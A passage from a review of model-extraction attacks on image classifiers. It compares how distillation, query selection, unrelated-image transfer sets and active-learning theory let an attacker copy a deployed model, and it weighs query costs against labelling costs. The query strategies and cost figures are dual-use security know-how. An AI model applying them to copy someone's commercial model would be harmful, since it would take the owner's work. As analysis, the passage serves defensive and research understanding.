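These students were trained with far more teacher outputs than an attacker could afford. Frank and Davis used the teacher's predictions to choose many of the images so that its classes would be evenly represented, so the teacher also had to classify images that the student never used. They also distorted and blended the images during training. If the teacher labelled each new version, 400 passes over 50,000 images took 20 million answers, which would cost at least $20,000 at $1 per thousand. Without the distortions and blending, the CIFAR-10 student trained on abstract patterns reached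 only 31.8%.

Students had more trouble matching more powerful teachers. Trained on food photographs, a student of a ConvNeXt-T, a newer network that started from ImageNet weights, reached 38.1% accuracy on pet breeds, while the ResNet-50's student reached 60.9%. Tripling the training time raised the accuracy of two students of another modern network by more than 7 points each, so some of the shortfall came from slow learning.

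### Even coverage of the classes

Frank and Davis attribute successful copying to how thoroughly the images sample the teacher's function. To measure this, they take the share of images the teacher assigns to each class, compute the entropy of these shares and divide it by its maximum. The score is 1 if all classes appear equally often. If the bird service labels 4,900 of 5,000 pictures "heron" and 50 each "sparrow" and "gull", the score is 0.10. Photographs of aircraft scored 0.12 with the CIFAR-10 teacher and produced a student with 11.4% accuracy. The abstract patterns scored 0.94.

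Coverage cannot be the whole explanation. The satellite teacher spread its predictions about as evenly over aircraft photographs as over coloured shapes (0.66 and 0.65), but the student reached 59.0% with the aircraft photographs and 98.1% with the shapes. The aircraft collection is much smaller and more uniform.

Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, tested balance more directly. They drew noise images until the teacher assigned roughly the same number to each class. The student's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 70.2% on clothing images and from 14.4% to 31.3% on CIFAR-10. The balanced and unbalanced sets were both noise, so this gain came from balance. But the CIFAR-10 teacher was 83.0% accurate, so balanced noise was still a poor substitute for real images. An attacker would also use up a query on every noise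 image discarded.

Another of Frank and Davis's experiments gives the most direct support for a link to adversarial examples. They used the CIFAR-10 teacher to alter the aircraft photographs slightly, so that pairs of them fell on either side of the boundaries between classes. The student's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 88.1%. This supports a narrower version of Correia-Silva and colleagues' idea, that pictures from outside the task are useful if they show where the boundaries are. Computing such alterations normally requires the victim's weights, but an attacker can compute approximate ones on the copy, as Yu and colleagues did.

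### Crops of a single photograph

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, cropped, rotated, sheared and recoloured a single picture many times, then trained a student from random weights to match the teacher's probabilities on the resulting patches. With a photograph of animals, the student reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100. Students that learned from the teachers' own training images reached 95.3% and 78.1%.

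The content of the picture strongly affected the student's accuracy. In a comparison with a smaller student, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 66.1% with the animals, 64.9% with a busy city street, 39.7% with a photograph from the Hubble telescope and 19.5% with noise. Crops of a crowded scene contain many edges, textures and colours even if they show few of the 100 classes, so the student can learn how the teacher responds to these features. Students also did better on CIFAR-100 when the teacher gave more detailed answers, reaching 68.7% with full probabilities, 64.7% with the top five and 60.8% with labels.

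*Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) nevertheless argues that a distillation-style attack succeeds only if the queries are close to the victim's training data. The two positions are easier to reconcile if closeness mainly reduces the number of queries needed. Frank and Davis also found that the student learned most efficiently from the teacher's own images. An attacker limited to 5,000 queries cannot make up for distant images by using many more of them, as a distiller with unlimited access to the teacher can.

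### Students that do not match their teachers

If a student only had to reproduce a function, training it on enough of the teacher's answers should make the two agree on almost every input. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found this for LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture as its teacher, trained on hundreds of thousands of additional characters, agreed with it on more than 99% of test images. For a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, adding generated images to the original ones raised agreement only modestly, and it stayed far below 99%.

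The student could have represented the teacher exactly, so a lack of capacity does not explain the mismatch between them. Stanton and colleagues found that their students did not match the teacher even on the images they had trained on. They identify the difficulty of optimisation as a key cause, which more queries do not directly address. Another possible cause is that many different students fit the teacher's answers on the transfer set but disagree on test images. Unrelated queries should make this problem worse, and more varied ones should reduce it. In the idealised last-layer case, neither problem arises, because enough independent images leave a single solution that the attacker can calculate.

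The CIFAR-100 student was more accurate than its teacher when it trained on few images, and raising its fidelity then lowered its accuracy. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a copy has learned the victim's function. Fidelity is imperfect evidence too, because any two accurate networks agree on many images. Stanton and colleagues propose also measuring how well the teacher agrees with a student of a different, independently trained teacher. Only the difference between the two fidelity measurements reflects what the student learned from its own teacher.

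A student can also acquire properties of its teacher that accuracy does not measure. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared students of a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher, selecting only students that were no more accurate than the ResNet-18. Images altered to fool the ResNet-50 still fooled these students more often than they fooled the ResNet-18.

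### Extraction as active learning

The experiments do not say how many queries an attacker needs in general. Chandrasekaran and colleagues look for guarantees in the theory of active learning. They assume that the victim f* belongs to a class of functions F that the attacker knows, such as all linear classifiers with d inputs. The attacker sends at most q inputs, receives f*(x) for each and produces a function f̂. An error measure Err, fixed in advance, gives its distance from f*. The attack is an ε-extraction with complexity q and confidence γ if, for every f* in F,

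Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ

The probability is over the attacker's random choices.

Active learning theory has two main settings. In the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) setting, candidate inputs come from the distribution of the task's real data, and the learner decides which to have labelled. In query synthesis, the learner may construct any input at all. Chandrasekaran and colleagues choose query synthesis because an attacker can send anything to a service. Their central observation is then almost immediate. If a query-synthesis learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, an attacker who runs the same procedure has an ε-extraction with complexity q and confidence 1 − δ. Known results about learners become results about attacks:

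| Victim's class of functions | Answer | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, d inputs | exact number | d + 1, with no error |
| Linear classifier, d inputs | label | about 2d log(1/ε) in experiments |
| Decision tree with m nodes and n yes/no inputs | label | polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and log(1/δ) |

In their tests, recovering a 64-input linear classifier of digit images took 900 label-only queries, which would cost nine cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. When the service gave the wrong label at random 40% of the time, the attack took 36,546 queries, which would cost $3.65. They also adapted active learning to kernel support vector machines (classifiers that can draw curved boundaries), decision trees and random forests, and ran experiments on the first two.

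In the one-feature classifier, the saving comes from using earlier labels to choose the next query. Suppose the attacker sees only labels and knows that f = 0 gives "sparrow" and f = 4 gives "warbler". Each query at the midpoint halves the interval that contains the boundary, so ten queries narrow it to 4/1,024, or about 0.004. Random values of f would need on the order of a thousand queries for the same precision.

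### Why the guarantees do not reach deep networks

An attacker with a folder of photographs cannot carry out this search. The folder may contain no picture with f = 2, and even an attacker who can edit pixels may not know how to make one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues raise a similar problem for kernel methods, where a point in the feature space is a valid query only if some real input maps to it.

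The PAC setting allows a fixed pool, but its guarantee covers only the distribution the pool comes from. If the attacker draws photographs of kitchens and trucks, the guarantee limits how often the copy disagrees with the victim on kitchens and trucks, but not on birds. Shafran and colleagues' bent line is an extreme example, since a copy could be perfect on both sides of the victim's data and wrong in the middle.

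The theory also requires a class F that the learner can search. Many active-learning algorithms track the functions that are still consistent with the answers and stop when few remain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues write that analysing how a query changes this set is very complicated for deep networks, and leave it to future work. Even for simpler classes, the number of labels needed can range from the order of log(1/ε) to the order of 1/ε, so choosing queries well may not reduce it. This is consistent with the uneven gains from the selection rules that Pal, Jindal and colleagues tested.

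Some researchers recover neural networks almost exactly by other means. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) does this using only the labels a network outputs, and demonstrates the attack on networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The attack needs too much computation and too many queries to work on networks with many neurons. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) cites a theoretical result that networks with random weights become exponentially harder to learn as they get deeper. This result doesn't rule out copying a deployed classifier, because it covers only algorithms that learn from statistical averages of the data, and trained networks do not have random weights.

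### Distributional equivalence

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, make the distribution of queries part of the definition of a successful copy. Draw an input Q from some distribution and record it with the label that the victim predicts, then do the same for the copy. The copy is distributionally equivalent to the victim if

D( (f_victim(Q), Q) ‖ (f_copy(Q), Q) ) = 0 for every distribution of Q

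Here D is a divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two distributions are the same. Restricting Q to the victim's own data and measuring agreement instead of divergence gives fidelity. Drawing Q uniformly from all possible inputs gives functional equivalence, in which the two models match on every input.

The full definition is very strict because it covers every distribution, including those that always yield the same picture. The copy therefore has to match the victim's output on every picture. An attacker with unrelated photographs can directly reduce the divergence only over those photographs, but needs it to fall over pictures of birds as well. The definition separates these two divergences but doesn't imply that reducing the first reduces the second, so the attacker has to rely on something like shared features.

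If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it equals the average cross-entropy loss minus the average entropy of the victim's answers. For the bird service's teapot and the half-trained copy, D is 0.085, the gap between the loss and its minimum. Karmakar and Basu print an upper bound that subtracts the entropy of the copy's answers instead. For the teapot, that bound is the loss of 0.887 minus an entropy of 1.030, or −0.143. A divergence is never negative, so the bound cannot hold in general if entropy has its usual meaning.

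They use the bound to motivate a rule for choosing queries, favoring images on which the copy is uncertain. Their experimental results do not depend on the bound. Using only labels and about 1,000 to 8,500 queries from public datasets, their copies of image and text classifiers reached roughly 60% to 95% of the victims' accuracy. One attack used ImageNet photographs to copy a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into a different kind of network.

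## Reassessments of what these attacks save the attacker

Stealing a classifier makes commercial sense only if it costs less than building one, and most of the experiments described so far did not compare the two costs. Shafran and colleagues, who devised the bent-line example, compared them and concluded that the practical threat is often exaggerated, because the attacker's costs are similar to the victim's.

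They count three costs in building a model: collecting the data, labelling it and training the network. Leaving training aside, a theft that takes m queries saves money over building a dataset of n images if

m × (price per query + cost of collecting the image) < n × (price per label + cost of collecting the image)

For CIFAR-10, they estimated that labelling would cost the developer $2,000 with Google's annotation service and $2,400 with Amazon's, which charged $0.04 for each of 60,000 images. They treated collection as free, because anyone can gather images of cats and ships from the internet. Compared with the $2,400 bill, an attack that generates its own images and needs 20 million queries breaks even only if a query costs less than $0.00012, about a tenth of what commercial services charge. An attacker who needs just 3,000 images of the right kind could pay up to $0.80 per query.

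### Attacks with and without the victim's own images

To find out how much of the attack's success comes from the attacker's data, Shafran and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy and gave the attacker a random share of its 50,000 training images. One version of the attacker queried only those images, and its copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 5,000 of them and 92.1% with 25,000. Another version also queried other pictures, such as random noise or photographs of house numbers, to bring the total to 50,000 queries. The extra pictures improved the copy's accuracy by up to 50% when the attacker had 500 training images, but by at most 1.4% when it had 25,000.

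The table gives some of the copies' accuracies in per cent.

| Victim's own images | Other queries | Copy from labels | Copy from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | noise | 26.4 | 47.2 |
| 500 | house numbers | 68.1 | 75.3 |
| 5,000 | noise | 81.3 | 82.6 |

The researchers conclude that access to data like the victim's matters more than anything the attacker does, including how the attacker chooses queries. The first and last rows support this, since 4,500 more real images added 35 points or more. But the second row is good evidence against it. House numbers show none of the ten classes, yet sending them instead of noise raised accuracy by 28 points when the victim returned probabilities and by 42 when it returned labels. The attacker with 500 real images and many house numbers came within 4 points of the attacker who had 5,000 real images and sent nothing else.

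The researchers also reran Knockoff Nets against its victim classifiers for common objects, birds and indoor scenes. ImageNet queries again helped a lot when the attacker had few of the victim's images, especially for objects and indoor scenes.

### Spoiling the answers to unrelated images

Shafran and colleagues suspected that unrelated images work only because ordinary victims give informative answers to them. To test this, they built a victim whose answers to such images are uninformative. For each picture, it softens the original classifier's output with a temperature of 2 and returns the real answer if the resulting confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it finds the group of training images the picture most resembles, swaps that group's class for another, and returns made-up probabilities typical of the new class. The fake answers look plausible and stay consistent for similar pictures,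 so a copy trained on them learns boundaries unrelated to the task.

Against this victim, the extra queries lost most of their value, and some copies did worse than copies trained without them. That confirms the condition behind the bent-line example, but the original victims had not been built to mislead, and unrelated images worked on them. A service using such protection would also lose accuracy. The victim's own accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.4% at a confidence threshold of 75%, and to 84.1% at a threshold of 90%. The researchers present the system as a measuring device, not a defence.

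They also estimate that a picture made of random pixels has only a 0.00001% chance of falling within the CIFAR-10 victim's domain. This figure is fragile because they count a picture as inside the domain if the victim's confidence is above 90%, and 59% of random pictures passed that test before they softened the victim's output. Random pixels also poorly represent the images available to an attacker who can download ImageNet.

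### When the victim's labels are worth paying for

Shafran and colleagues found that the victim contributes little beyond labels when the attacker already has the right images. They trained copies on the victim's own training images, using the victim's probabilities, its top class alone, or the correct labels as targets. All three kinds of copy learned at about the same speed and reached nearly the same accuracy. They describe the victim as a "labeling oracle", which the attacker could replace by hiring annotators.

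A victim's answers can be better training labels than human annotations. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, the victim was a network with 193 million weights, trained on a billion Instagram images. The attacker had ImageNet's pictures but not their labels. Copies trained on the victim's answers beat networks trained on ImageNet's correct labels, but only by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top five. The best copy made with a tenth of the pictures, about 130,000, ranked the right class first 64.5% of the time, far below the victim's 84.2%.

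An attacker can still save a lot on labels. Annotating 130,000 pictures would cost $5,200 at Amazon's price, while the same number of queries would cost $130 to $195 at typical prices.

These attacks save the attacker less when the attacker has plenty of unlabelled images from the task and a method that learns from them. The same researchers used MixMatch, a semi-supervised method, to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. With 250 queries, their copy reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 53.4% when it learned from the labelled images alone. With 4,000 queries it reached 93.3%, while the victim's accuracy was 95.8%. But anyone with these images could have paid about $10 to have 250 of them labelled by hand, so the 250-query attack saved almost nothing.

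Shafran and colleagues name medical data as a likely exception, because experts have to label it. The gallbladder classifier that Raj and colleagues attacked had outperformed both radiologists, so no annotation service could easily have matched its labels. But unrelated photographs have worked worst on medical tasks, as with the eye-disease copies, so an attacker who wants these expensive labels probably needs to query the classifier with medical images.

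### Queries per training image

Those who hold the opposite view argue that unrelated images are free and a query costs far less than collecting and annotating an image, so an attack can save money even if it sends many more images than the victim was trained on. The table compares the query budgets of the first demonstrations with the victims' training sets, assuming $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries and $0.04 per label.

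| Victim | Training images | Queries | Queries per training image | Cost of queries | Cost of labelling the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 23,300 | 60,000 | 2.6 | $60–90 | $930 |
| CUBS200 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 10 | $60–90 | $240 |
| Indoor67 | 14,300 | 60,000 | 4.2 | $60–90 | $570 |
| Diabetic5 | 34,100 | 60,000 | 1.8 | $60–90 | $1,360 |
| Copycat CNN, objects | 45,000 | 3,420,662 | 76 | $3,400–5,100 | $1,800 |

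At these prices, one label costs as much as 27 to 40 queries. All four Knockoff Nets attacks stay well below that ratio. The Copycat CNN attack exceeds it, but would not have at the cheap tier used in its attack on Microsoft's service. The estimated labelling costs for birds and eye disease are certainly too low, since $0.04 pays for someone to recognize a cat or a truck, not for an ophthalmologist's opinion.

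This weakens one part of Shafran and colleagues' case. They limited most attackers to one query per image in the victim's training set, calling this the largest cost-effective budget. That would be true if a query cost as much as a label. Under their own formula, the limit is about 30 times higher if the photographs are free. For the bird classifier, their cap allowed 6,000 queries, a tenth of the number Orekondy and colleagues had used.

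A high ratio of queries to the victim's training images shows that each answer about an unrelated picture improves the copy less than one labelled training image improved the victim. It does not show that the attack needed that many queries, which Copycat CNN did not test. The ratio also depends on the size of the victim's training set. The eye-disease classifier in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* was trained on 85,108 images, so 100,000 queries came to only 1.2 per image.

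The sums are also trivial next to the wages of the person who runs the training. Labelling the bird images would cost $240 and yield a classifier with 76.5% accuracy, while $60 to $90 of ImageNet queries yields a copy with 68.0%. The comparison matters much more for a victim trained on millions of expertly labelled or private images, but few of these experiments attacked such a victim.

### A cheaper attack with chosen photographs

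Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, agree that earlier work overstated how much copying a model saves the attacker, and propose an attack that saves more. Their attacker has no images from the task but knows the names of the victim's classes. A language model compares these with the names of the ImageNet categories, and the attacker draws more pictures from the categories that match most closely. For the bird service, "goldfinch" would score high and "teapot" low. Scoring the categories takes a single pass over a list of names and uses no queries.

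The attacker also softens the victim's probabilities by taking their logarithms, dividing by a temperature and applying the softmax again. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal, so the copy learns from the differences among all the classes. This requires unrounded output, because a probability rounded to zero has no logarithm.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 victims and copies.

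| Network | Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | | 95.0 | 77.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues' copy | 100,000 | 94.4 | 72.3 |
| Copy made with Karmakar and Basu's selection rule | 100,000 | 90.7 | 69.5 |
| Copy made with generated pictures | 20 million | 40.6 | 7.3 |

At typical prices, the 100,000 queries would cost $100 to $150, compared with $2,000 for labelling CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This answers the cost critique well, at least for a service that returns full probabilities. The comparison with generated pictures is less reliable. Zhuang and colleagues got 87.4% on CIFAR-10 with the same type of attack and the same number of queries, so Zhu and colleagues' 40.6% may be due more to how they ran the attack than to the attack itself.

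Many of the queries were also probably problem-domain images, because ImageNet overlaps with the CIFAR-10 classes and selecting images by name targets that overlap. The gap between the copy and the victim grew from 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 5 points on CIFAR-100, whose classes are finer.

### Accuracy-seeking and fidelity-seeking attackers

Annotators can replace the victim when the attacker wants an accurate copy, but not when the attacker wants fidelity, meaning a copy that gives the victim's answers even when they are wrong. Suppose the bird service mistakes a heron in fog for a gull. A human annotator can supply the label "heron" for an attacker seeking accuracy, but an attacker seeking fidelity needs the label "gull", which only the victim can supply. Shafran and colleagues evaluated only attacks that seek accuracy, so their argument about labels does not apply to attacks that seek fidelity.

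*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* ranks the attacker's goals by difficulty. Accuracy is the easiest, fidelity is harder, and functional equivalence, a match on every possible input, is the hardest. Nobody can recover the exact weights from answers alone, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a common type of network, for example, doubling all the weights into one unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged.

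Random variation in training keeps a copy from perfect fidelity. It comes from the starting weights, the order of the images and the graphics processor, which may add up numbers in a different order each time. Small differences grow over many training steps, so two copies trained on the same transfer set label images near the boundaries between classes differently.

The researchers measured the effect with a classifier of clothing pictures that was about 90% accurate. They trained copies with the same method as the victim and varied only the sources of randomness. When the copy's starting weights and image order differed from the victim's, fidelity was 93.4% on test pictures, 67.1% on pictures altered to fool the victim and 60.2% on noise. When both matched, so that only the processor's behaviour could differ, fidelity rose only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%.

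This limits the attacker because when two copies disagree about a picture, at most one can match the victim. If they disagree on 6% of pictures, their average fidelity cannot exceed 97%, however many answers the attacker bought. The limit varies by task, though, and Pal and colleagues' copy of a digit classifier reached 98.8%.

An attacker who only wants accuracy can ignore most of this, but a buyer of the copy may not be able to. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* copied classifiers of census records, including one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and made thousands of variants of each copy by switching off a small random share of its units. With at most 3% switched off, the variants still agreed closely with the victim overall. Yet on the income task, between 20% and 74% of people got a different prediction from at least one variant.

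That range makes the problem look worse than it is, because with 5,000 variants even a rare disagreement will appear. The variant that differed most from the original copy contradicted it on 8% to 10% of people, which is a better guide to what could happen to someone who owns a single copy. These were variants of one copy of a small network for tabular data, so the figures do not carry over directly to separate thefts of an image classifier.

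### Why published attacks are hard to compare

Ranking attacks by accuracy means little if their costs and goals differ this much. In an August 2025 audit of 47 attacks on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues proposed comparing two attacks only when the attackers know the same things. They distinguish attackers by their query data (the same kind as the victim's, from the problem domain, unrelated, or none), the output they see (labels, probabilities, or explanations), and whether the copy has the victim's architecture, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations.

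The largest group, with unrelated images, labels only and different architectures, contains at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none. Even within a group, no measure of success appears in every paper. Twelve papers report how often pictures altered to fool the copy also fool the victim, but the size limit on the alterations ranges from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger alterations fool any classifier more easily.

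The audit also found that all but two of the 47 papers attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10 objects, handwritten digits or clothing. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, often no more than one per training image, so both Knockoff Nets and Copycat CNN used more queries than most. Attacks without real images typically needed over 100 queries per training image. Deployed systems may allow far fewer queries than these attacks use. The audit cites a survey of practitioners in which most models could not be queried from outside at all, and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries.

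The proposed groups are necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient. By the audit's criteria, Copycat CNN belongs with the label-only experiment in Knockoff Nets, although Copycat CNN sent 3.42 million queries to copy nine classes and Knockoff Nets sent at most 40,000 to copy 256. The "unrelated" category is also loose, because the audit kept a paper there if more than half of its images were unrelated. The auditors could not group papers by pretrained weights, because only 18 of the 47 papers report which weights the copy started from and only 7 report this for the victim.

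To address these gaps, the auditors recommend that researchers state exactly what the attacker knows, including the dataset behind any pretrained weights, and check the query images for overlap with the victim's data. Images that the victim labels for checking the copy should count towards the query budget. Researchers should report accuracy and fidelity together, always alongside the victim's own accuracy, and give the number of queries relative to the size of the victim's training set. The auditors also want each new component tested on its own against the plain attack. Jindal and colleagues' ensemble illustrates the need for this, because it had no counterpart trained on randomly chosen images.

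### What an attacker can do without any queries

Those recommended comparisons all involve attacks that query the victim. An attacker today can also download a general vision-language model, like the one in Stealix, and classify images without sending any queries. Such a model scores how well a text fits a picture. To classify a bird photo, the attacker scores it against "a photo of a sparrow", "a photo of a gull" and "a photo of a heron", and picks the sentence with the highest score. This requires the class names, so it would not work in Orekondy and colleagues' worst case, where the attacker sees only numbered classes.

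Zhu and colleagues matched class names with the text half of MobileCLIP, a small model of this kind. Their attacker could therefore have used the whole model to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes without querying the victim. Their main comparison includes only attacks that query the victim, so it does not show how much of the copy's 94.4% the attacker could have reached this way.

An attacker can also ask an image generator for pictures of each class and use the requested class as the label. Experiments with generated pictures in 2025 suggest that how much queries then add depends on the victim. The pretrained CIFAR-10 victim that Oliynyk and colleagues attacked in *Attackers Can Do Better* put nearly all such pictures in the requested class, so training on the requested classes would probably have produced a similar copy, with an accuracy of about 74%. For the satellite classifier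 that Zhuang and colleagues attacked, using the victim's labels instead of the requested classes raised the copy's accuracy from 29.9% to 59.0%.

A copy's accuracy should therefore be set against what the attacker could reach without the victim, in the same way as against chance:

share of the gap closed = (copy's accuracy − no-query accuracy) / (victim's accuracy − no-query accuracy)

This gives 0.43 for the satellite classifier, which was 98.2% accurate, although the copy's relative accuracy was 0.60. If the small labelled baseline in Copycat CNN counts as the no-query option, the Copycat CNN copies closed 90% of the gap on objects, 73% on crossings and 8% on facial expressions.

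The same correction applies to fidelity, or how often the copy agrees with the victim. The networks trained on ImageNet's correct labels, without any queries, had 83% to 95% top-five agreement with the Instagram-trained victim on test images. Training on the victim's answers raised this by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

The no-query option is likely to be weakest where class names carry little information about what the images show. For example, a manufacturer's classifier may sort photographs of parts by the company's own defect codes, and a downloaded model can't identify "type 7" from the name alone. An attacker would have to learn what it looks like from the victim classifier's outputs or from an employee.
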